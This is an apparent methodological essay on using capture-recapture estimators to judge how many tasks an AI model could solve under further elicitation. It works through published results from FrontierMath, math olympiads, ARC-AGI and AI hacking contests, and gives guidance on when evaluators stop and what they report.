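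A setting can also leave a vulnerability with only one finder. For example, an integer overflow in a video decoder shows up only if a particular error detector is switched on. Several teams had included that detector, but only Trail of Bits' system handled the case correctly. In the table, this looks the same as a vulnerability that takes exceptional skill to find. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the other misses to similar causes, such as full disks and programs that wouldn't build.

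Judging the estimates against 63 is also slightly unfair. All 63 vulnerabilities existed, but some may have been too hard for any system of this kind to find within the budget, so an estimate of what more systems like these would find could reasonably be a little lower. It's hard to argue that it should be as low as 54, the number the systems found between them, because a plain fuzzer found two of the nine they all missed.

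### Using a fuzzer as a second sample

Those two come from a separate experiment in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without any language model, on the test programs that could reach the planted vulnerabilities. The fuzzer had 16 processor cores for each program and up to six hours per run. Three runs together found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities.

The seven systems found 22 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer did not. The other 32 of their 54 must therefore be among the fuzzer's 34. That is enough for a two-sample estimate, with the seven systems merged into one column and the fuzzer as the other:

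54 × 34 / 32 = 57.4

Chapman's version gives an estimate of 57.3 vulnerabilities with a standard error of 1.5, so the 95% interval ends at about 60, below the true total of 63. The two samples together found 56, so the estimate implies that one or two were left to find, but there were seven.

This is better than Mt's 54.1 but still too low, and both biases described earlier probably contributed. All seven systems ran fuzzers, and the one in the experiment came from Team Atlanta's software, so the two columns share methods. The vulnerabilities also varied widely in difficulty. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats.

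The seven faults that both samples missed were, by subtraction, two in C and five in Java. The two in C were hidden behind several steps of scrambling or encryption that the language models couldn't reliably work through from start to finish. To explain the Java misses, Zhang and colleagues point to a PDF-reading test program in which the organisers had planted six faults that make it hang or run out of memory. Hangs look nearly identical from outside, so the software that discards duplicate reports merged different faults into one.

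No estimator could have accounted for that last group using the vulnerabilities the systems found. Every team filtered out duplicates, and more teams with similar filters would have kept discarding the same faults.

The semifinal would have been a harder test. Carney's slides show that its entrants found only 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities, leaving 37 to estimate instead of nine. The slides don't show how the teams' finds overlapped.

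Anyone can check an estimate made from fuzzing by leaving the fuzzer running to see whether it finds more than predicted. But the draws aren't independent, because a modern fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program. In the final, Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same vulnerability before it ran out of resources and crashed. Counting each input as a separate capture would make that vulnerability look extremely easy to find, although it was the only one the system proved.

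### Applying the results to elicitation teams

The NASA readers resembled elicitation teams in the ways that most affect the estimators. There were only a few of them, they worked separately on the same material, and some faults were much easier to find than others. The advice to have at least four teams and to use a model that lets tasks differ in difficulty should therefore apply to elicitation too, as should the expectation that the estimate will usually be too low.

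Chao's extreme overestimates may be less of a problem for elicitation. They are most likely when f2 is very small, and the two teaching documents had fewer than 30 faults each. A benchmark with several hundred tasks will usually have a larger f2, unless the teams solve very few of them. But having more tasks does not reduce the bias from unequal difficulty.

That bias could well be worse for AI tasks than it was at NASA. The official totals for the inspected documents count only faults that somebody eventually noticed, so they include none that are almost impossible to find. A benchmark, however, may contain many tasks that a model would solve only once in a thousand attempts. The 5% to 16% figure is therefore better read as what the estimators can achieve under good conditions than as a margin of error for a solve table.

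Differences between teams may also matter more. They were small enough to ignore at NASA, but in the DARPA final one system proved 43 vulnerabilities and another proved one. However, DARPA's teams chose their own language models, which gave them different strengths and weaknesses. Teams that elicit a single model share all of its weaknesses, so they have fewer ways to solve tasks that the others miss.

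Briand and colleagues suggest adding a fixed percentage to the estimates of a model that is consistently too low. A company could calculate that percentage from its own past inspections. AI evaluators don't yet have past solve tables where the true number of solvable tasks is known, and a percentage borrowed from NASA's documents would be a guess.

Evaluators can borrow the method of testing every subset. With results from eight teams, they can run the estimators on every group of four and compare each estimate with the number of tasks solved by at least one of the eight. The true total is at least that number, so any estimate below it is too low. In the invented example, the two-team estimates average about 50 solvable tasks, but the five teams together solved 56, so an evaluator could detect the bias without knowing that the true total is 80.

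## What the estimators say about published AI results

No published solve table covers several teams eliciting one fixed model. The nearest AI results come from benchmarks and contests in which the model changed along with the team. These results can still be used to test the estimators, because other entrants or later runs often solved more of the same tasks, but they can't show how many unsolved tasks a single model could solve. None of the publishers used capture-recapture methods, so every capture-recapture estimate below is a new calculation from their published counts.

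### Two systems on FrontierMath

In October 2025, Epoch AI counted how many of 290 FrontierMath problems various models had solved at least once. GPT-5 had solved 134 in 32 runs, and ChatGPT Agent had solved 142 in 16 runs. All the models together had solved 165, including 13 that neither GPT-5 nor ChatGPT Agent had solved. These two had therefore solved 165 − 13 = 152 problems between them, and both had solved 134 + 142 − 152 = 124 of those.

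The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 134 × 142 / 124, or 153.5 solvable problems. Chapman's version gives 153.4 with a standard error of 1.3. The two sets of solved problems contain 152 in total, so both estimates leave only one or two still to solve, but other models had already solved 13 others.

GPT-5 and the agent might not have been able to solve those 13. But Epoch AI wanted to know how many tasks at least one current model could solve, and the estimate of that number was at least 11 too low. Under the bias formula for equally good teams, a small variation in difficulty (a CV² of 0.075) is enough to cause an error this large.

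### Six batches of runs

Epoch AI's six batches of runs can serve as six columns, but they differ greatly in size, from a single run of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to 52 runs of many models. The model o4-mini has its own batch and also appears in the batch of miscellaneous experiments, so those two columns partly repeat each other.

Exactly one batch solved each of 25 problems, so f1 is 25 and the first-order jackknife gives 165 + (5/6) × 25, or 186 problems. That is 64% of the list. The Chao estimate also needs f2, which Epoch AI didn't publish:

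165 + (5/6) × 25² / (2 × f2) = 165 + 260/f2

| Problems that exactly two batches solved (f2) | Chao estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 217 |
| 10 | 191 |
| 17 | 180 |
| 25 | 175 |
| 33 | 173 |

The other published figures narrow this down. Epoch AI says that the models other than GPT-5 and the agent solved 46% of the problems, or about 133. If "other models" means the other four batches, simple subtraction gives a three-column table:

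| GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent | Other models | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 107 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 125 |

The 17 problems in the second row have exactly two solvers among the six batches, so f2 is at least 17. Only the rows with 9, 4 and 13 problems could contain more. Ten of those 13 have a single solver, which leaves at most 9 + 4 + 3 = 16 more. So f2 is between 17 and 33, give or take one because 46% is rounded, and the Chao estimate is between 173 and 180.

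The three-column table also allows some comparisons:

| Estimator | Six batches | Three columns |
|---|---|---|
| Mt | 165 | 166 |
| Chao | 173 to 180 | 174 |
| First-order jackknife | 186 | 184 |
| Second-order jackknife | 185 to 193 | 188 |
| Three-team formula | | 197 |

Merging four batches into one column hardly changes the Chao and jackknife estimates, which is reassuring given how arbitrary the batches are. The three-team formula is much less stable. Its estimate of 197 depends on GPT-5 having solved exactly one problem that nothing else solved. If GPT-5 had solved two such problems, the estimate would rise to 229.

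### The problems that only the agent solved

The agent accounts for 14 of the 25 problems in f1, and only the agent had web search. No FrontierMath problem can be solved by look-up alone, but according to Epoch AI some require adapting fairly obscure results, so search should help.

An evaluator with only the other five batches would have a union of 151 solved problems. The 17 problems that only GPT-5 and the agent solved would have one solver, so f1 would be between 28 and 32. Dividing f1 by five gives a Good-Turing forecast of about 6 new problems from the next batch, but the agent added 14.

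Leaving out GPT-5 instead makes the forecast too high. The remaining five batches have an f1 between 41 and 50, which forecasts 8 to 10 new problems, but GPT-5 added only one. Most of that f1 comes from problems that only the agent had solved. GPT-5 solved 17 of those 31 problems, but they didn't add to the union because the agent had already solved them.

The figure of 186 comes from mixing two definitions of "solvable", one that includes web search in the budget and one that excludes it. Either definition is defensible, but if search is included, only one of the six columns used the full budget, and the table is little evidence of what other models would solve with it. If search is excluded, the agent's column doesn't belong in the table.

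### Extrapolating the pass@N curve

Epoch AI's own estimate used a different method. For each of its two main systems, it plotted pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts:

| Runs | GPT-5 problems solved | Gain from doubling, in points | ChatGPT Agent problems solved | Gain from doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | | 80 | |
| 2 | 101 | 5.4 | 99 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 114 | 4.5 | 117 | 5.9 |
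| 8 | 123 | 3.3 | 130 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 130 | 2.1 | 142 | 4.0 |
| 32 | 134 | 1.5 | | |

Here, the gain in pass@N fell by about one percentage point with each doubling of N. Some earlier evidence had suggested that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, so that each doubling would add the same amount and the score would eventually reach 100%. If the gains keep shrinking at the observed rate, GPT-5 would gain another 0.5 points from 64 runs and then nothing, so Epoch AI put its limit below 50%. The agent would gain 3, 2 and 1 more points from the next three doublings, for a limit of about 55%.

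Epoch AI calculated a limit for all models by starting from the 57% of problems already solved and adding 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and the agent, as if the two would solve none of the same new problems. It then added 6 points for all other models, a figure it describes as an assumption. The result is 70%, or 203 problems.

The rule for the gains works well for short extrapolations. It predicts from GPT-5's first eight runs that 133 problems will be solved after 32 runs, and the actual number was 134. From the agent's first four runs, it predicts about 142 after 16, which matches the actual number. These tests are probably easier than a real forecast, because a pass@8 figure usually averages over many choices of eight runs from the full set.

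If Epoch AI did average in that way, the curve is an accumulation curve with runs in place of teams, and it sets an upper limit on the jackknife estimate. On such a curve, each run adds no more than the one before. GPT-5's last 16 runs added 4 problems, an average of 0.25 each, so the 32nd added at most about 0.25. The number of problems solved in exactly one of the 32 runs is 32 times that last step, or at most about 8. The first-order jackknife estimate for GPT-5 is therefore at most about 142 problems, or 49%. The same argument gives at most 57% for the agent. Both figures are close to Epoch AI's, although the methods differ.

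Neither method can detect a large group of very hard problems. Suppose 50 of the unsolved problems each had a 1 in 1,024 chance of being solved per run. Going from 32 runs to 64 would solve about 1.5 of them, which is the 0.5-point gain that Epoch AI predicted. But going from 512 to 1,024 would solve about 12, a gain of 4 points, so the gains from doubling would shrink and then grow again. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't rule out a curve that keeps rising very slowly, and its extra runs on ten unsolved problems were too few to rule out a group like this.

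The Chao estimate of 173 to 180 is meant as a minimum, while Epoch AI reached 203 by adding up gains generously. Together they give a sensible range for how many of the tasks then on the list the October 2025 models could have solved.

### One model in two set-ups

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of the same model, GPT-5 Pro, on the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, one in the web app and one on Epoch AI's usual scaffold. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, so they had four in common. Lincoln-Petersen gives an estimate of 6 × 6 / 4 = 9 solvable problems.

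*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, three months later, Epoch AI found a faulty grader had wrongly failed GPT-5 Pro on another problem. That raised the number solved to nine, but it doesn't confirm the estimate, because the correction changes the estimate too. If only one of the two runs had solved the extra problem, the new estimate is 7 × 6 / 4 = 10.5. If both had, it is 7 × 7 / 5 = 9.8. With numbers this small, one wrong result can change the estimate by as much as the number of hidden tasks it is supposed to measure.

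### FrontierMath since October 2025

Epoch AI suggested interpreting later scores by looking at which problems the new models solve. If they mostly solve problems that some model had solved before, they have become more reliable, but if they solve many that no model had solved, their abilities have grown.

The best data on this come from Tier 4. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run in January 2026, models had solved 13 of its 48 problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and four new ones, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 18 problems (38%), only one of them new. Epoch AI also ran GPT-5.4 ten more times, which added one more new problem and brought the number ever solved to 20.

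Recent models had already solved nearly all of the 18 problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved. But at least eight of the 18 were still unsolved in October 2025, because models had solved only nine problems by then, or ten counting the regraded one. Over a few months, most of the progress can look like better reliability, even if the number of solved problems doubles within half a year.

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published such a breakdown for Tiers 1–3, the 290 problems in the estimates above. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on those tiers, still less than the 57% that models had jointly solved by October. The list of problems then changed in the corrected version of June 2026. FrontierMath is now close to solved. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In September,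 Epoch AI's *AI in math* put the newer GPT-6 Astra first on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability.

On Tiers 1–3, 87% of the 285 private problems is about 248, 83 more than models had solved by October 2025. Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in those tiers, so the corrections, rather than better models, could account for all 83. Digital Applied (2026) reports that all models' scores rose while their ranking stayed similar, which also suggests that many correct answers had been marked wrong. On Tier 4, the corrections can't explain all the additional solves. Fable 5 solved about 36 of the 41 private problems that remained. Even if 20 of those were old solves and 12 were corrected problems, the other four must have been new solves of uncorrected problems.

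The errors also make it hard to judge the estimates for 2025. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 public and private problems in Tiers 1–3. If no model could have received credit for any of these as originally written, only about 166 of the 290 private problems were solvable at the time, and models had already solved 165. Many of the errors probably didn't prevent a model from receiving credit. But Lincoln-Petersen may have been too low by about 12, as it seemed, while the jackknife and Epoch AI's limit were both too high.

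### Five winners and a much larger field

The second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest, in 2025, had 50 problems. The five winning teams scored 33, 34, 28, 25 and 25, and together solved 38. Model Mt needs only these six numbers. At N = 38, the estimated chance that all five teams miss a given problem is

(5/38) × (4/38) × (10/38) × (13/38) × (13/38) = 0.0004

so the estimate is 38.0, which means no hidden problems. The whole field of over 2,000 teams solved 47.

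The Chao and jackknife estimates depend on f1, the number of problems solved by exactly one team. The table that would give f1 is unpublished, but the teams' scores limit how large it can be. The five teams had 145 solves in total. If nine problems had one solver each, the other 29 would need 136 solves. Each team can contribute at most 29 of those, and no more than its own score, so the maximum is 29 + 29 + 28 + 25 + 25 = 136, which is exactly enough. If ten problems had one solver each, the other 28 would need 135 solves, but the teams could contribute only 134. So f1 is at most nine, and the first-order jackknife estimate is at most 38 + 0.8 × 9 = 45.2, which also falls short of 47.

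Nine extra problems from about 2,000 extra teams is not a large miss, and some of the nine may have been lucky guesses. The winners were also the strongest teams in the field rather than a random sample, and they brought their own models, so even a perfect estimate for teams like them could differ from the number solved across the whole field.

OpenAI's o3-preview later solved all 50 problems when the organisers also counted its second-ranked answers, so the last three weren't broken. A contestant still might not have been able to solve them, because o3-preview was a much stronger model and ran outside the contest's computing limit.

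### A best score and a union

Even less information is available for the first public contest on ARC-AGI-1, in 2020. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks and that all entries together solved 49%. There were 100 private tasks, so other entries solved at least 29 that the best one missed, which is more than half of all the tasks solved.

The gap alone can't show how many solvable tasks were still unsolved. Suppose the 49 solved tasks came from equally good, independent entries that solved 20 each, and that all solvable tasks were equally hard:

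| Number of entries | Estimated solvable tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 102, capped at 100 |
| 5 | 55 |
| 10 | 49 |

If there were three entries, a union of 49 means that they overlapped little, so many solvable tasks probably remained unsolved. If there were ten, they would have solved almost every solvable task. The entries in the real contest differed greatly in quality, which makes a calculation from two numbers even less informative. An evaluator would need to know how many entries solved each task, and releasing f1 and f2 would help a lot.

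All the solves in 2020 came from some form of brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%. An estimate based on these entries would therefore cover what more brute-force programs could solve and miss tasks that needed another approach.

In 2024, a team that trained its model further on each task's examples scored 55.5% on the same private set. Chollet and colleagues say that program search and direct prediction of the answer tend to solve different tasks. Each reached about 40% at best in a single entry, and the top open entries combined them. As with web search on FrontierMath, a new method can solve far more tasks than you would estimate from the earlier entries.

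Chollet and colleagues also say that combining the entries could technically have scored 49% in 2020. That may be too optimistic, because the contest allowed only a few answers per test input and a combined system would have had to choose which entries' answers to submit. The union, which counts a task if any entry got it right, is still the right number for estimating what is solvable.

### When every agent solves the same challenges

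In March 2025, the training company Hack The Box and Palisade Research, the organisation behind Petrov and Volkov's study, ran a hacking contest with 20 challenges for humans and AI agents. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), five of eight AI teams solved 19 challenges. Petrov and Volkov instead list seven agents from six teams, since Palisade entered two, with scores of 19, 19, 19, 19, 18, 14 and 14. Their list is the better source because it gives each agent's name, score and leaderboard position, while Hack The Box doesn't identify its eight teams.

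Both accounts lead to the same estimate. Hack The Box says that the AI teams together missed only one challenge, so the four best agents must all have solved the same 19. Each of those has at least four solvers, so f1, f2 and f3 are zero. Mt, Chao and the jackknife all estimate 19 solvable challenges, all of them already solved.

Yet 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, so the last one wasn't broken, though an AI agent of the time may not have been able to solve it. The seven agents' failures don't rule this out either way. If each agent had a 35% chance of solving it, all seven would still fail about 5% of the time, and with a 10% chance they would fail 48% of the time.

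Hack The Box suggests that the challenge may have required inspecting a program while it ran, which it says AI agents can't do. That is doubtful because at least two entries used Claude Code, which can run programs. Hack The Box also suggests that the program's code may have been too heavily scrambled, but says neither explanation is confirmed.

A list this easy gives the estimators almost no information. Petrov and Volkov had set the difficulty so that their simpler agent would solve about half the challenges. It solved 14, and most of the others solved nearly everything. When almost every solved task has several solvers, the table contains no information about tasks of intermediate difficulty, so it can't indicate that one might remain unsolved.

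The same organisers held a harder contest a week later, with 62 challenges. The best agent solved 20, and Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. The estimate depends on how many challenges both the best agent and Palisade's agents solved, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose Palisade's agents solved five different challenges in total. If the best agent also solved all five, Lincoln-Petersen gives an estimate of 20 solvable challenges. If it solved three of them, the estimate is 33. If it solved only one, the estimate is 100, which would be capped at 62, the number of challenges in the contest. The agents also had very different limits, because Palisade's weren't designed to interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required.

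In a later Hack The Box contest, in November 2025, humans again solved challenges that no AI team did. The best AI-augmented team solved 32 of 36 challenges and a human team solved all 36, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams left three challenges unsolved, so together they solved 33. The other AI teams therefore added only one challenge to the best team's 32, and such a small gain could easily suggest that the AI teams had solved every solvable challenge.

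### A mathematics benchmark with later answers

The most useful recent data come from 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in spring 2026. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports how many questions models solved in each of four stages of testing. By the end, models had solved 99 of the 100.

| Data | Solved so far | Estimated solvable questions |
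|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 and Stage 2, as two columns | 84 | 85.8 |
| The two models in Stage 3 | 92 | 94.8 |
| Stages 1–2 merged, and Stage 3 | 98 | 99.1 |
| The nine configurations in Stage 4 | 96 | 96 |

Stage 1 gave ten models one attempt each and solved 59 questions. Stage 2 gave three models 20 attempts each and solved 80, including 55 of the 59 from Stage 1. The two stages together solved 84, so the estimate of 85.8 suggests that only about two more were solvable. The true number for those models is unknown. Stage 3 used stronger systems, one of them with web search and code execution, so its extra solves don't show that the estimate was wrong for the earlier models.

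The Stage 3 estimate is a clearer failure. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 88 questions in three attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think solved 56, and they had 52 in common. That gives an estimate of 94.8 solvable questions, about three more than the 92 the two models solved between them. But earlier and mostly weaker models had already solved six of the eight questions that both missed. The third estimate, 99.1, matches the final number, but with 98 questions solved it could hardly have been far off.

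Stage 4, in September 2026, used nine configurations of newer models with one attempt each. They solved 96 questions, none of which had only one solver. With f1 at zero, the Chao estimator and the first-order jackknife both give an estimate of zero solvable questions left unsolved. But models had solved three of the other four questions in earlier stages.

Stump and colleagues note that weaker models with 20 attempts had solved two of those three. That would be expected if a model gets such a question right about one time in 20. Nine single attempts would all fail 63% of the time, while the 60 attempts in Stage 2 would nearly always include a success. The estimate may not have been far off if "solvable" means within reach of one attempt per configuration, but the nine columns had too few attempts to estimate what is within reach of 20. The questions had also been public since June, which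 might have helped the newer models on some of them, so the overlap may reflect more than ability.

Two models in Stage 4 ran in both normal and Pro mode, and switching modes is closer to changing the elicitation than to changing the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions in normal mode and 91 in Pro mode, with 89 solved in both, for an estimate of 92.0. GPT-6 Astra solved 91 in normal mode and 88 in Pro mode, with 85 solved in both, for an estimate of 94.2. Each estimate is almost the same as the number of questions solved in at least one mode, because the two modes fail on largely the same questions.

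Estimates from repeated runs of one model have a similar limit. In Stage 2, GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions at least once in 20 attempts. It solved 12 of these questions in only one to four of those attempts, so f1 is at most 12 and the first-order jackknife estimate is at most 86. This estimate covers further attempts with the same set-up but can't predict the effect of new tools, which can be larger. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of the questions with web search but no way to run code, often using up its whole token budget on repeated searches. With a code interpreter and a higher effort setting, it solved 90.

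## Deciding whether to stop and reporting the result

Several estimates from published results implied that almost no solvable tasks remained, but other entrants or later runs solved more. An evaluator deciding whether to stop should therefore give a high estimate more weight than a low one.

### High and low estimates

Differences in task difficulty and shared methods both lower the estimate, so if it is still high, the teams have probably missed at least that many tasks, and elicitation has been insufficient. The evaluator should first rule out false solves, teams that specialise in different tasks, and a very small f2, since any of these can raise the estimate. In the invented example, no team specialises and every solve is genuine, so the Chao estimate of 13.5 hidden tasks is good evidence that five teams were not enough.

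A low estimate could mean that few hidden tasks remain, or that the hidden tasks are too hard to affect the overlap. Suppose the 40 hard tasks in the example had a solve probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Five teams would then solve about 42 tasks, and the hard ones would add only two to f1. The Chao estimate from the expected counts would be about one hidden task, while the true number would be 38.

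It's fair to object that a lower bound close to the union is still some reassurance. Suppose that after five independent teams, no task has exactly one solver. If the list had eight or more tasks with a solve probability of 0.1, this would happen less than 5% of the time. By the same standard, the list could still contain:

- 7 tasks with a solve probability of 0.1
- 13 at 0.05
- 60 at 0.01
- 600 at 0.001, if it is long enough

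In each of these cases, a sixth team would add fewer than one task on average. So the objection is correct about the next team, but the table gives very little information about the total.

### When more teams find nothing new

Evaluators may also want to stop because recent teams have solved no new tasks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the inputs to its findings about AI agents. How much weight such an absence deserves depends on how likely the search was to find something.

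A task with solve probability p escapes t independent teams with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. For a 95% chance that at least one team solves it, t must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small:

| Solve probability | Teams needed for a 95% chance of a solve |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

These numbers apply to a single task, and solving all of several tasks takes more teams. In the invented example, a 95% chance of solving all 24 hidden tasks would require 59 further teams.

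When additional teams solve nothing new, a similar calculation gives an upper limit on the number of new tasks the next team should solve on average. That average is Σpᵢ, where pᵢ is the chance that a team solves hidden task i. The chance that m more teams all fail to solve any hidden task is the product of (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ over those tasks, which is at most e^(−m × Σpᵢ). This chance falls below 5% once Σpᵢ exceeds 3/m, so the 95% upper limit on the average is 3 tasks after one team with no new solves, 1 after three such teams, and 0.3 after ten.

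The evaluator has to choose m, the number of teams to recruit, in advance. Someone who keeps recruiting until three teams in a row add nothing will sometimes stop only because those teams happened to find nothing new. Even with m fixed, an average of 0.3 newly solved tasks per team doesn't determine how many tasks remain, because it could come from three hidden tasks that each team has a 0.1 probability of solving or from 300 with a probability of 0.001 each.

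All of this assumes independent teams. Suppose 29 teams fall into ten groups, and the teams in each group share so much that they always succeed or fail together. They then count as only ten teams. If each team has a 10% chance of solving a task, the chance that all of them miss it is about 35% instead of 5%. A limitation shared by every team is worse. If there is a 50% chance that a task needs something none of their scaffolds can do, adding teams cannot raise the chance of a solve above 50%.

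The hidden tasks may also depend on one another. If all 24 in the example needed the same trick, and each team had a one-in-ten chance of thinking of it, a team would add nothing 90% of the time instead of 8%. The 3/m limit would then be far too low.

Finding 29 independent teams would be difficult anyway. Petrov and Volkov invited 14 startups, researchers and AI labs to their first hacking contest, and only two accepted. The other outside teams contacted the organizers.

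### Whether to pay for another team

Evaluators will usually stop because another team costs too much for what it is likely to find. A simple rule is to hire one more team if the number of new tasks it is expected to solve, multiplied by the value of each new solve, exceeds the cost of the team.

Elicitation costs vary a lot between teams. In Petrov and Volkov's contest, one team spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another spent 17, and both solved 19 of the 20 challenges. At $100 an hour, their time would have cost about $50,000 and $1,700. The organisers offered a prize pool of only $7,500, so the contestants presumably bore much of the cost themselves.

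Suppose hiring a sixth team costs $20,000. In the invented example, the Good-Turing forecast is that this team will solve 2.6 new tasks, so each new solve should cost about $7,700. The evaluator should hire the team if a new solve is worth $10,000, since the forecast solves would be worth $26,000, but should stop if a new solve is worth only $5,000, since they would then be worth $13,000.

The evaluator then updates the forecast after each team. Using expected counts, the rule leads to these stopping points:

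| Value of a new solve | New solves needed to cover the cost | Teams in total | Hidden tasks remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 4 | 5 | 24 |
| $10,000 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| $20,000 | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| $40,000 | 0.5 | 21 | 4 |

Stopping can therefore be reasonable when many hidden tasks remain, as long as the evaluator doesn't report that elicitation was complete. The forecast of 2.6 typically varies by about 0.6 due to chance, so a forecast close to the break-even point shouldn't be the only basis for the decision.

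If the evaluator wants only new solves, the next team can skip the 56 tasks that others have already solved, which would save more than half of its running costs. But its results then can't move any task from f1 to f2, so the evaluator can't use them to update the estimate.

Staff at the EU's AI Office and Joint Research Centre propose a similar comparison for AI evaluations in general. They suggest checking whether an evaluation provides enough information about a risk, whether a less burdensome one would provide as much, and whether the information justifies the burden (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026). The next-team forecast could be one of the numbers used in that comparison.

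Briand and colleagues wanted something similar for software inspections, a cost model that would weigh unnecessary reinspections against missed faults. They had no cost data, so they treated overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. But they warned that underestimating the remaining faults may do substantially more harm, because people then stop inspecting too early. Underestimating the dangerous abilities that remain undiscovered in an AI model is probably also more harmful than overestimating them.

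### When one task matters more than the rest

The rule above gives every new solve the same value. That is reasonable for a mathematics benchmark, but on a list of cyberattacks, one unsolved task might matter more than all the others combined.

One solution is to give each task a weight wᵢ for the harm that could follow if the model can do it. The expected weight of the next team's new solves is Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ. By the same argument as for the unweighted forecast, this is roughly the total weight of the tasks with exactly one solver, divided by t. This forecast is a poor basis for a decision when it depends heavily on one task. If one of the 13 tasks with exactly one solver in the example has a weight of 50 and the others have a weight of 1, the forecast is 62/5 = 12.4, but if a second team had also solved the heavy task, it would be 12/5 = 2.4.

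The evaluator knows which unsolved tasks are dangerous, so it is better to look at those individually. The next team should solve about 2.6 of the 44 unsolved tasks. Suppose one of the 44 is dangerous, and finding out before release that the model can do it would be worth $1 million. If it is a typical unsolved task, the next team has about a 6% chance of solving it. That chance alone is worth about $59,000, nearly three times what the team costs. The dangerous task may well be harder than average, in which case the chance is below 6%. The evaluator could also put most of the remaining budget into that task.

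The number of people who will use the model matters too. If an attempt at a dangerous task has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, five teams that each try it once will almost certainly all fail. But if 3,000 users each try it independently, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will succeed.

When the stakes are high, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend testing until the upper bound on the risk, not only the estimate, is below what the developer will tolerate. With five teams in the solve table, the 95% interval for the sixth team's new solves runs from 0 to about 22, so an evaluator who followed this advice would nearly always continue.

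### What to report

A report should contain enough information for someone else to recalculate the estimate and disagree with it:

- The exact model version, the budget, and what counts as a solve.
- The solve table or, if it would reveal too much about dangerous tasks, at least the counts f1 to fₜ.
- The union and the number of tasks on the list, which is the upper limit on any estimate.
- At least two estimators with their intervals, usually Chao and the second-order jackknife.
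- The forecast for the next team.
- The result of probing a random sample of the unsolved tasks, including how much effort went into each one.
- Known dependence between teams, such as shared scaffolds, prompts or staff.
- The checks for guessing, cheating and broken tasks, and what they found.

If there is only room for one paragraph, the invented example could look like this:

> Five teams elicited the same version of the model on 100 tasks, with equal budgets, and together solved 56. Of these, 13 were solved by only one team, 5 by two, 9 by three, 16 by four, and 13 by all five. The Chao estimate gives a probable minimum of 70 solvable tasks (95% interval 60 to 100, capped at the 100 tasks tested), and the second-order jackknife gives 72 (59 to 85). Both are probably too low because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. A sixth team from the same pool should solve about 2.6 of the remaining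 tasks (0 to 22). The evaluators also drew ten of the 44 unsolved tasks at random, and similar teams made 29 more attempts at each. They solved five, which suggests that about 22 of the 44 were solvable (10 to 34). No two teams shared a scaffold, and reruns confirmed the solutions found by only one team. These figures apply to teams like these five, and other methods might solve more.

The probe is the most informative part of this paragraph because it tests the unsolved tasks directly. Without it, a reader might take 70 or 72 as the likely total.

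### When to report only the counts

Sometimes the table can't support an estimate. The evaluator should then publish the counts and explain the problem, because readers tend to remember a number and forget the caveats. The main warning signs are:

- There are fewer than four teams, the minimum that Briand and colleagues recommend. Two teams that each solved nearly everything are a possible exception.
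- The teams used different models, tasks or budgets.
- The evaluator can't tell failed attempts from tasks that a team never tried.
- No one has checked the tasks with one solver for guessing and cheating.
- One team or one special tool accounts for most of f1.
- No task has exactly two solvers, or the estimated number of hidden tasks is larger than the number of unsolved ones.
- Nearly every solved task has several solvers.

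### What official guidance asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), has the most detailed requirements. Companies that sign the code must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model. Their elicitation abilities must at least match those of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must test it with the kinds of tools and scaffolds they expect it to have in use. Evaluation teams also need adequate computing budgets and enough time, which under the code means at least 20 business days for most risks.

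These requirements cover methods and resources. A company could meet them without showing how much another team would add.

Companies' own reports have the same gap. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compares eight developers' reports with the code's elicitation requirements. It lists techniques that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported, and marks the other five developers "Not Mentioned". OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber evaluations. In fifty independent attempts, a model has a 95% chance of solving at least once a task that it gets right 6% of the time, but that figure applies only to the set-up used.

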